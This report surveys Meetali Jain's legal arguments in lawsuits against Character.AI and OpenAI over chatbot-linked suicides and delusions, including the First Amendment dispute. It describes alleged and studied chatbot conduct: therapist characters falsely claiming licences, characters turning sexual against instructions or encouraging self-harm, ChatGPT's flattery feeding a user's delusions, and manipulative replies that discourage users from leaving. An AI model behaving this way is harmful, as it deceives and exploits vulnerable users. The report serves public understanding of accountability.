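# Meetali Jain's public arguments on AI chatbot accountability

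## Who Meetali Jain is and which lawsuits lie behind the commentary

Meetali Jain is a US lawyer who represents people suing the makers of AI chatbots. In 2023 she founded the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit legal organisation known in 2026 as Tech Justice Law. In October 2024 it joined a law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, in suing Character.AI on behalf of Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The two groups describe the suit as the first US wrongful death case against an AI company. They have since sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

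Character.AI is an app where people talk with AI "characters" that imitate fictional figures, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Some users treat it as a companion chatbot, meaning one used for an ongoing personal relationship, although the company told Marketplace's *Can close connections with AI chatbots harm kids?* (2025) that its business is entertainment, not companionship.

### From detainee cases to chatbots

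Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team* gives the fullest account of Jain's career, starting after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jain represented detainees the government accused of terrorism, including at Guantanamo Bay, and organised in South Asian and Muslim communities facing surveillance and racial profiling. She also practised at two law firms, taught human rights and constitutional law in the US and South Africa, and clerked for a justice of South Africa's Constitutional Court.

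Jain came to technology later and, by her own account, partly by accident. In *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), a podcast episode from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which works to prevent mass atrocities, she traced the change to the 2016 presidential election and the alarm over online disinformation that followed. She began working on disinformation in 2017, while at the campaign group Avaaz. Her first questions were about elections, but she was soon looking at ethnic hatred. In 2018 and 2019 she and a small team studied Facebook posts against Rohingya and other Muslims in Assam, in north-eastern India. They sent the company spreadsheets of hateful posts, and it took down perhaps a third. Facebook's leadership then offered to make the team a "trusted partner" in moderating content, which Jain thought absurd given how few resources her team had compared with the company.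 She still uses the spreadsheets to explain why she targets a product's design rather than particular pieces of content, since new posts replace the ones that are taken down.

Jain moved to Reset Tech in 2021 to work on US technology law and policy, and grew frustrated there. She told the Global Centre that, whichever party held the presidency, industry lobbyists defeated most bills before a final vote, and opponents immediately challenged in court any that passed, arguing they were unconstitutional. She concluded that the real work of holding companies to account was happening in the courts.

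She named no bills, but examples of both parts of the complaint are easy to find. Miller and Lennett (2024), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*, noted that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 that July, while the House had yet to take it up on the floor. The delay alone does not prove that lobbying caused it. Court challenges sometimes fail. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* includes a September 2025 statement welcoming a federal appeals court decision that let California restrict addictive social media feeds.

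Jain at first planned for the Tech Justice Law Project to play a supporting role. It would find experts for lawsuits that private lawyers or state attorneys general had already brought, and file amicus briefs, in which outsiders to a case present arguments to the judge. About a year into the project, Garcia wrote to her.

Jain told the Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024) that the email arrived on a Friday afternoon, about two months after Sewell's death in February 2024. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) puts the contact in May. Jain phoned Garcia and, she said, recognised within minutes the case her organisation had been waiting for, because it involved a concrete harm to a child when public debate about AI had been mostly hypothetical. A year later she recalled that she had to look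 up Character.AI after the call, since the last chatbots she remembered were clumsy customer service tools. A youth organisation she called for help already knew all about it.

By July 2026 Jain estimated that around 250 people, roughly 80% of them men, had contacted her organisation about harms they attribute to chatbots. These people were looking for a lawyer, so the figure doesn't measure how common such harm is among users.

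### The law the suits rely on

Congress had passed no law on chatbots and children that Garcia could sue under. Jain told Marketplace that the lawyers therefore turned to two older bodies of law: product liability and consumer protection, which bars unfair and deceptive business practices.

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries their defective products cause. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A design defect is a flaw in how the company planned the product, so every copy has it, unlike a mistake in making one copy. Plaintiffs often try to prove a design defect by pointing to a safer design the maker could have chosen. Garcia's lawyers proposed several for Character.AI, including parental controls, warnings inside the app, a subscription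 fee to keep children out, and removal of the features that make a character seem human. A company can also be liable for failing to warn customers of a danger it knew about.

This body of law doesn't fit software well. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Miller and Lennett that the suit would be hard to win because courts have historically reserved the word "product" for physical things and hesitate to blame a film or a video game for self-harm. Calo thought courts should reconsider, and found the claims about deceptive trade practices more promising in the near term.

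Two legal protections for companies come up throughout Jain's commentary. The US First Amendment shields speech from government restriction, and a private company can raise it as a defence in a lawsuit because a court's judgment is an act of government. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. One reason to doubt that it covers a chatbot's replies is that they come from the company's own model. Calo did not think it would protect Character.AI. The company's main defences in court were that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims and that its app was not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead.

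### The suits against Character.AI

The following accounts of Garcia's case and the OpenAI cases are based on the plaintiffs' allegations. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024) filed Garcia's complaint in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida on 22 October 2024. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Garcia later agreed to drop Alphabet. Besides product liability and deceptive trade practices, she sued for negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress and unjust enrichment, a claim to gains that a company ought not to keep. She asked for damages, content filters, warnings to parents and limits on the use of children's data in training.

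In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the judge set out Garcia's account, which the law required the court to take as true at that early stage. Sewell began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. Over the following months he withdrew to his room, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. Sewell died shortly after a last conversation in which the character urged him to "come home". Jain has publicly accepted that other things in his life may have played a part.

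Google is in the case because Garcia alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas built the forerunner of Character.AI's technology as Google engineers, that Google declined to release it on safety grounds, and that the two then left to found their own company. Google supplied that company with computing power in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its technology and rehired both founders. A Google spokesperson told On with Kara Swisher's *Did a Chatbot Cause Her Son’s Death?* (2024) that the two companies are unrelated and that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

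Two parents, identified only by their initials, filed the second suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas on 9 December 2024. They sued the same five defendants on behalf of two minors, J.F. and B.R. They allege that several chatbots encouraged J.F. to harm himself, and that one suggested killing his parents might be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. They also allege that both children encountered sexualised content. The claims largely match Garcia's, with the Texas consumer protection statute in place of Florida's. Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies* also lists violations of the federal law on children's online privacy.

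By mid-November 2025 the two legal groups had six cases pending against Character.AI. The defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026, as ABC 17 News reported, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

### The suits against OpenAI

Press coverage often links Jain with *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which she was initially co-counsel. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) names Jain as co-counsel alongside the firm Edelson PC, but she no longer held that role by mid-November. In a memorandum in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Jain and her colleagues stated that the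 Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare and file the original complaint but had ceased to be counsel. They gave no reason. Edelson alone now represents the Raines.

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in California state courts, with a third firm joining them in the Shamblin case. All seven name OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants and concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to get ahead of Google. They also blame specific design choices: a memory that stored intimate details across conversations, imitation of human empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user felt.

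Tech Justice Law (2025) announced the suits as alleging "assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter", among other things. Those are crimes, which private plaintiffs cannot prosecute. The main claims in the court papers are civil. All seven suits claim product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. For the four deaths, the lawyers also claim wrongful death and negligence per se, the rule that breaking certain laws counts as negligence in itself. They presumably rely on the criminal statutes for that last claim.

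| Case | Filed | Court | Person at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 22 October 2024 | Federal, Middle District of Florida | Sewell Setzer III, 14; died |
| *A.F. v. Character Technologies* | 9 December 2024 | Federal, Eastern District of Texas | J.F. and B.R., minors |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (Jain's organisation has left the case) | 26 August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Adam Raine, 16, California; died |
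| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas; died |
| *Fox v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Joe Ceccanti, 48, Oregon; died |
| *Lacey v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Amaurie Lacey, 17, Georgia; died |
| *Enneking v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Joshua Enneking, Florida; died (26 in the press release, 32 in the court papers) |
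| *Irwin v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Jacob Irwin, 30, Wisconsin |
| *Madden v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Hannah Madden, 32, North Carolina |
| *Brooks v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Allan Brooks, 48, Ontario |

The three living plaintiffs in the November suits say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Irwin, for instance, alleges that it assured him he had discovered a way to bend time. In a statement to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards help.

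On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to bring twelve such cases, including *Raine*, before a single judge. Jain's side had argued that the cases share the same defendants and the same version of the product, and that separate courts might rule inconsistently. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. Tech Justice Law announced further suits against OpenAI in June and July 2026.

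### Where Jain has argued in public

Jain speaks as a lawyer for one side, and the programmes she appears on have seldom included the other. The Center for Humane Technology, which produces the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, advised the lawyers on both the Garcia and Raine suits. Jain appeared with Garcia, her client, on Kara Swisher's show and on Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (2025), and Character.AI replied to both programmes only in writing. The main exception is Tech Policy Press' *AI Companions and the Law* (2025), where Jain spoke alongside two academic specialists who had no announced role in her cases.

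| Date | Appearance | Others taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | *Your Undivided Attention*, Center for Humane Technology | Tristan Harris (host), Camille Carlton |
| 5 December 2024 | On with Kara Swisher | Megan Garcia |
| 14 January 2025 | Machines Like Us | Taylor Owen (host), Megan Garcia |
| 5 March 2025 | Marketplace | Stephanie Hughes (host) |
| May 2025 | Op-ed in Mashable | |
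| 15 June 2025 | Tech Policy Press podcast | Justin Hendrix (host), Clare Huntington, Robert Mahari |
| July 2025 | *Your Undivided Attention*, second appearance | |
| 8 October 2025 | Georgia Senate study committee, as listed by Tech Justice Law | Megan Garcia, Melodi Dinçer |
| October 2025 | Conference in Montreal | |
| 3 December 2025 (date of transcript) | Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect podcast | Jaclyn Streitfeld-Hall (host) |

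## Character.AI's product and Jain's argument against designing for engagement

Jain argues that investors reward Character.AI for the time people spend on its product, and that making a chatbot seem human keeps them there longer. Some users, the argument continues, come to depend on it and withdraw from the people around them. The company could have foreseen this, so it should answer for the harm. Jain made the argument across several interviews, and other people supplied parts of it. The evidence is fairly good on incentives and human-like design, but much weaker on whether the product causes dependence and withdrawal.

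### From attention to intimacy

Jain told Marketplace in March 2025 that the industry was moving from the "attention economy" of social media to an "intimacy economy". A social media company profits from holding people's attention, mostly by selling advertising. A companion app offers a relationship, and its makers present it as an answer to loneliness. Jain fears that children who form such relationships will become less able to form them with people.

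Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, also uses the phrase in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), arguing that companies can make money from the emotional intensity of a user's bond with the product. Muldoon and Parke (2025) develop an academic version of the idea in *Cruel companionship*, arguing that companion apps turn intimacy into something to sell while ruling out a truly reciprocal relationship. Their article is theoretical, so it clarifies the idea but doesn't test it.

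On the Center for Humane Technology podcast in November 2024, host Tristan Harris described a "race to intimacy". Harris reasoned that a start-up with a billion-dollar valuation has to sign up as many people as it can, of any age, and keep them talking. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, provided most of the episode's analysis of human-like design. Carlton described characters that apologised for replying slowly, saying they had been having dinner, or begged the user never to leave. Carlton believed Character.AI built in such behaviour to keep people online.

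Jain emphasizes that developers control these features and could make a chatbot behave differently. She told Marketplace that there is no sentient, uncontrollable AI at work.

Jain isn't exaggerating when she talks about investors boasting of how much time users spend, and the best support for her claim comes from an investor in Character.AI. In *Investing in Character.AI*, Wang (2023) announced that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a funding round and that she would join the company's board. Wang praised the "conversational empathy" with which the product holds a customer's attention, and reported that millions of users spent "a whopping two hours per day" on it. She also suggested that Character.AI might end loneliness.

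The time users spend chatting doesn't directly produce profit, though, because every reply uses computing power. Jain says Google supplied Character.AI with at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of it. According to Wang, long conversations were also useful because the company fed them back into its model, which improved the product and so attracted more use.

Developers of smaller apps described the incentives more bluntly to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Minh Luong, who built the site OpenCharacter, said the aim was to "just maximise engagement". Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone, allows ten free messages a day and earns money when people subscribe. If users go quiet for several days, his system emails them messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo's business depends more on users' attachment than on how long they spend online, which fits the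 idea of an intimacy economy. However, he had only about 400 users, and his methods aren't evidence of what Character.AI's engineers intended.

Jain told Marketplace that companies were designing in a "race to the bottom" because unsafe design had no repercussions for them. She used the phrase again in 2026 about small sites picking up Character.AI's former users after the company restricted access for teenagers.

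### How long people use the app, and how old they are

Jain treats the two-hour average as a modest estimate because families have told her that their children spent six, seven or eight hours a day on the app. Both figures can be right, since use of these products can be very uneven. Luong said his average user spent about 30 minutes a day, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. Families who talk to a lawyer are probably those whose children were among the heaviest users, so their reports don't show that the average is too low.

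More recent figures are lower than Wang's. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives 80 minutes a day, citing the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, compared with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. In November 2025 TIME reported 70 to 80 minutes for more than 6 million daily users. Wang did not say whose time she was averaging, so use may have fallen or the two companies may have counted differently. People seem to spend about as long on Character.AI as on the big social media apps. If it is more dangerous than they are, as Jain believes, the reason has to be what happens during that time.

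Jain also told Marketplace that an estimated 60% of the app's 20 million monthly users, or 12 million people, were between 13 and 25. She called the estimate anecdotal and gave no source, although The Decoder also describes most users as Generation Z or younger. A bigger problem is that the age band includes both children and adults, so the estimate doesn't show how many users were children.

### Product tests and "user-created" characters

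Before the November 2024 podcast, Jain's side had run several rounds of tests on the app. The testers created characters with explicit instructions not to kiss or do anything sexual, and Jain said the characters became sexual within minutes. Therapist characters insisted that they were real people with licences and doctorates, and were convincing enough that the testers sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. Jain's side was trying to win a lawsuit, and she did not say how many trials the team ran or how often the characters behaved properly. The tests show that these failures could happen, which matters for a product open to children, but they don't show how often.

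Two consumer groups later reported a similar problem in *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026). A single researcher, playing an adult with depression, exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. One character falsely claimed to have a licence. All five promised confidentiality, although the company's terms allow it to use and commercialise what people write. Five conversations are too few to estimate how common this is, but they suggest that the problem Jain described persisted after the company's first round of safety changes.

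Character.AI partly blames users, telling Machines Like Us that inappropriate user inputs often lead a model to produce inappropriate replies. Users also create many of the characters. Jain calls this a "fiction of user autonomy". She and Carlton explained that a creator can supply a name, a picture and some general instructions, but the company's own model generates every reply. Harris compared the company's position to that of a social media firm disclaiming responsibility for what its users post.

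The test with non-sexual characters addresses this defence. If the model overrides a creator's instruction, the creator can hardly be responsible for the result. The argument is weaker for false credentials. Hengesbach and Winters found one character whose profile described it as "a licensed therapist". Presumably the character's creator wrote that, and would then share some of the blame. But Character.AI offered the character to the public even though its own rules prohibited medical advice.

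### What the founders and Google could have foreseen

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Jain argues that the harm here was "entirely foreseeable", pointing to research on the dangers that was available before the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, left Google. Carlton added that both founders had co-authored a Google paper discussing what can go wrong when people treat an AI system as human. The worry is much older. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was shocked by the delusions it could induce in ordinary people.

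Jain finds the marketing to children especially hard to excuse. She said Apple's and Google's app stores had listed Character.AI as suitable for everyone, or for ages 12 and up, until shortly before Garcia sued. She also noted that the developers can see a child's conversations but parents can't.

All this makes a strong case that the founders could have expected people to become attached. The case that they could have expected a teenager's death is weaker, and a defendant would emphasize that.

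Jain says that Google aided and abetted the harm under either of two versions of events. In the first, Google tacitly approved of the founders leaving to build what it would not release itself, and backed them with computing power. Harris described this as common practice in Silicon Valley, where a start-up takes the legal risks and a large company buys the results later. In the second, Google merely knew about the dangers and supplied the computing power anyway.

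The second version has better support. If Google declined to release the founders' technology, as Garcia alleges, it probably saw a danger, but that is weak evidence that it wanted someone else to release it. Character.AI told Machines Like Us that the 2024 deal was a one-time licence and that the companies have no ongoing relationship. Neither that reply nor Google's denial addresses the computing power.

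Clare Huntington, a Columbia law professor who appeared with Jain on the Tech Policy Press podcast, thinks it is a mistake to start by treating a companion chatbot only as a product or service. She argues in the Columbia University article that it is a new kind of relationship. She would borrow from family law, which protects people in intimate relationships where one side has more power. A regulator might then ask whether a user can detach. Huntington shares Jain's concern about design, but she focuses on an attachment that grows over months, which a product-defect lawsuit may not capture well.

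### Entertainment, and other causes of harm

Character.AI supported its claim to be an entertainment company by telling Marketplace that many people use the app to invent characters and write interactive stories. That may well be true, but the label doesn't match its lead investor's pitch, in which Wang presented the company as pursuing "AI companionship". The label also does little to answer Jain's argument, which depends on users becoming attached, because people can become attached to a character in a story.

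Harris raised the harder objection, that something else caused the harm, by asking Jain whether Sewell Setzer had been predisposed. Jain didn't rule that out, but described how his conversations with the chatbot changed. The earliest ones her team could read were banter and factual questions. Over the following months, the Daenerys character drew him into a romance and asked him to save himself for her. Jain said it sometimes discouraged suicidal thoughts and at other times asked him to say more about them.

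US courts don't generally require a defendant to be the only cause of an injury, so Jain's concession doesn't necessarily defeat the claim. But the order of events can't show what would have happened without the app. A teenager who was already struggling might also have turned to the app more.

### What independent studies add

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School study (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested whether companion apps try to keep users from leaving. An AI model played the user on six popular apps, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, the researchers judged 37.4% of the replies emotionally manipulative, for instance because they made the user feel guilty about leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz and 26.5% on Character.AI. The sixth app, a wellness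 product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

Flourish is good evidence for Jain's claim that none of this is inevitable, since its makers evidently built a companion that doesn't pressure people to stay. The audit doesn't prove that anyone at Character.AI chose the tactics. A model might pick up clingy dialogue from its training data, and users may have created the popular characters the researchers talked to.

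The team also ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
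| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Human-like pleas keep people talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. But adults who used the chatbot once stayed less than a minute and a half longer on average. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app, which gives companies a reason to avoid the tactics.

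Evidence on dependence and loneliness is harder to interpret. Hengesbach and Winters cite an MIT study in which heavier daily users of chatbots were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. This correlation may simply reflect lonely people using chatbots more. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness. Maalvika Bhat, of Northwestern University, surveyed 344 Character.AI users anonymously and found patterns in their answers that included addictive engagement and emotional substitution. The survey shows that some users have these experiences, but not that the app caused them.

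Hengesbach and Winters' test suggests a more direct link between engagement and danger. Two of the five characters at first told the researcher to consult a doctor about stopping antidepressants, but dozens of messages later, both offered a plan for coming off them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards, too, can become less reliable in long conversations. If this is true of chatbots generally, a company that prolongs conversations also makes its own safeguards less reliable.

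### ChatGPT and adult users

Jain had never limited her argument to children. In March 2025 she told Marketplace that neurodivergent or disabled people, new mothers and people recovering from surgery might also get hooked, because they are more likely to be isolated. The OpenAI suits then extended the argument to a different kind of product, the general-purpose assistant ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their study because OpenAI, unlike the makers of companion apps, doesn't explicitly market it as an ongoing relationship.

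Jain's main example is Jacob Irwin, the cybersecurity worker and plaintiff with the time-bending theory. She told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in July 2026 that ChatGPT had assured Irwin he could use the theory to help his grandfather and sick people. When he expressed doubts, it told him he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. After Irwin went through a breakup, it told him the discovery would make him more attractive to future partners. Irwin spent several periods in medical and psychiatric facilities against his will. Jain credits his mother's persistence for his survival.

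Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, is more relevant to Irwin's story than the human-like design Carlton described, because in this account he did not fall for a fictional character. Hengesbach and Winters describe how sycophancy can be profitable: users tend to rate flattering replies more highly, training on those preferences produces more flattery, and people come back for it. Irwin's story fits flattery better than agreement because, as Jain tells it, he was sceptical and ChatGPT talked him out of it.

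OpenAI can adjust how its chatbot behaves. According to the Columbia University article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would now give adults more freedom. This supports Jain's emphasis on developers' decisions. But Altman also said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems.

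According to Jain, people often begin by asking a chatbot for holiday recommendations or dinner plans, and at the peak of a delusion or obsession may spend 10, 12 or even 16 hours a day with it. She based this on accounts from the roughly 250 people who had contacted her organisation. Those accounts can show what kinds of harm people report and how similar their stories are, but not how common the harm is, because the people chose to get in touch. Contented users had no reason to do so, and neither did people who were harmed but had never heard of Jain or never connected their troubles with a chatbot. Some of those who did get in touch may have been wrong about the cause.

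The same problem affects the finding that about 80% of them were men. That figure doesn't support the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's conclusion that chatbot addiction is especially prevalent among boys and men. Half of Character.AI's users are women, according to The Decoder. Men may be more prone to the delusions that Jain hears about, or they and their families may be more likely to look for a lawyer. Telling these explanations apart would take a study of ordinary users, including those who came to no harm.

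## Character.AI's free speech defence and Jain's answer to it

Character.AI's main defence against Garcia was that the First Amendment protects its characters' messages and so bars every claim, whether or not the app had harmed her son. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on this basis in January 2025. Jain replied that a chatbot's output isn't speech at all. The judge stopped short of agreeing with her but let most of the case go ahead. Jain's reply is legally weak in places, though part of the suit could probably have survived without it.

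### The company's argument from users' rights

Listeners' rights are the First Amendment rights of an audience to receive speech, whoever the speaker is. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' messages and that a judgment for Garcia would violate it. This argument didn't require the company to show that a chatbot has rights, or even to identify a speaker. Bomboy (2025) reports in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* that the company relied on Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision on corporate political spending, that the amendment's text refers to speech, not speakers.

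Many earlier rulings supported the company's defence. Clay Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, even where a minor's suicide or a killing followed. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, for example, a mother who blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son lost her case. The exceptions are narrow categories of unprotected speech, such as incitement and obscenity. Calvert added that Garcia wanted a court order changing how the characters talk, which would affect every user.

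Listeners can also have rights when the speaker has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that hindered the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of the foreign publishers.

### Whether speech needs a speaker with something to express

Jain and Camille Carlton answered this defence in a Mashable op-ed on 10 May 2025, after the court hearing and before the ruling. In the op-ed, which Creative Collaboration reposted as *Character.AI legal argument could open Pandora's Box of free speech rights* (2025), they argue that speech requires an intent to express something, and that a model that picks words by probability has no such intent, so there is no speech for listeners' rights to protect.

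They call the intent requirement a "cornerstone" of First Amendment law, but courts developed it for conduct rather than words. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), which Garcia's lawyers cited, the Supreme Court protected a man who burned a flag. Burning something often conveys nothing, so a court has to ask whether the person meant to send a message. Courts don't usually ask that when the case involves words, and the First Amendment protects even nonsense verse. Jain could fairly reply that courts had no reason to ask, because a human author had always chosen the words.

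Jain told MLex, a legal news service, more simply that chatbots may produce words, but without the expressive intent usually behind the words in a book or a song. Her side's legal brief compared Character.AI to a parrot. It also relied on a 1983 federal appeals decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had trained him to make sounds resembling English and objected to buying a business licence. The court refused to hear a claim that the city had infringed Blackie's right to free speech, because a cat is not a person. Character.AI replied that the passage about Blackie's rights, three sentences in a humorous footnote, had nothing to do with listeners' rights, which seems correct.

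TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief supporting Garcia that language models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disagreed in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), arguing that people make expressive choices that shape a chatbot's words. The company's engineers decide how the model should behave, and users write prompts and invent characters.

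This reply is awkward for Jain because she also emphasises human choices. When she argued that the product was defective, she said developers control how their chatbots behave. But Garcia's brief, as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, described the model as an unpredictable system whose workings people can't fully examine, "let alone control".

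The two positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of control. A company can decide that its characters will flirt, claim to be human or talk to 14-year-olds, yet not intend any particular sentence they produce, so it can be responsible for a foreseeable risk without being the author of each message. This argument is harder to maintain when the instructions are more specific, because a developer who tells a model to argue for a political position surely has something to express.

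Garcia's brief also argued that listeners' rights derive from those of a human speaker. *Lamont* is against her if that means the speaker must have First Amendment rights. But people wrote the foreign propaganda in that case, so it doesn't settle whether there can be a right to receive words that nobody meant.

Jain and Carlton also wrote that four Supreme Court justices had said AI may "attenuate" a platform owner from its speech. This was a reference to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The word "attenuate" comes from a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. She imagined a platform's owners telling an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaving it to work out which those were, and asked whether a human being had then made an expressive choice. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and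 Neil Gorsuch, asked whether an AI's decisions are as expressive as a person's.

The count of four justices is correct, but they were only raising questions, and their opinions don't bind lower courts. They were also discussing a company's right to choose among other people's posts, not an audience's right to read text that an AI writes.

### Whether the defence leads to rights for machines

Jain and Carlton warn more broadly that a win for Character.AI would start AI "creeping toward legal personhood". They concede that the company claimed rights for its users, not its chatbots, but say the result would be the same because the chatbots' output would be protected like human speech.

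That is true of the output, but it doesn't make the chatbot a person. The First Amendment protects the contents of a book, and nobody infers that the book has rights. Their comparison with corporations doesn't help much either. By their own account, US law recognised corporate personhood in the late 19th century and extended free speech protection beyond human individuals and groups only in the late 1970s. Personhood came first, whereas they predict that AI will get speech protection before personhood. The history does show that courts can extend rights step by step, further than anyone first expected.

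They connect the lawsuit with research on "AI welfare", into whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and say Anthropic is leading a campaign to convince the public that its products might one day be conscious. They probably mean the model welfare research programme Anthropic announced in April 2025, when the company said there was no scientific consensus on whether current or future AI systems could be conscious. Researchers in this field generally say they are investigating an open question and considering what precautions would be sensible in the meantime. They don't generally claim that today's chatbots are conscious, let alone that chatbots should have free speech.

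Moral consideration is also separate from freedom from liability. Cruelty laws protect cats, even though Blackie had no right to free speech, and a cat's owner can still be liable for what the cat does. Someone who thought chatbots might suffer could consistently want stricter duties for the companies that make them. Jain and Carlton have a better point about incentives, since a company might find it convenient to call its product an independent being after it has hurt someone.

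Their one example of AI "rights" already influencing policy is weak. A representative of Nomi AI, another companion company, said the company did not want to "censor" its chatbot with guardrails, although the chatbot had given a user instructions for suicide. The response is troubling, but the company may have been thinking of its customers' freedom or its sales rather than the chatbot's rights.

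### What Judge Conway decided

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on 21 May 2025, taking Garcia's allegations as true.

| Issue | Conway's answer |
|---|---|
| May the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights? | Yes |
| Is the model's output speech? | "Not prepared" to hold that it is at this stage |
| Is the app a product? | Yes, so far as the claims arise from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it |
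| Did the defendants owe a duty of care? | Garcia alleged enough, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Could Google be liable for aiding and abetting? | Garcia alleged enough, because Google tailored its computing services to the company's needs |
| Was there intentional infliction of emotional distress? | Garcia failed to state a claim |

Garcia lost on the first issue. Her lawyers had argued that Character.AI couldn't invoke other people's rights, but Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. She also agreed with the company that the intent requirement belonged to the test for conduct. In the same part of the ruling, she cited the decision about Blackie and noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no protection under the Bill of Rights, but she still considered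 the rights of its users.

The company still had to show that there was speech for its users to receive, and Conway thought it had made little effort to do so. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected, without explaining why the comparison held. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's part in the story, and Conway wanted the company to explain how a language model's output did the same. Drawing on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, she thought the output looked more like decisions made by an AI tool alone than like a human choice. She left open whether the output was speech, and the company could have raised the defence again with better arguments and more evidence.

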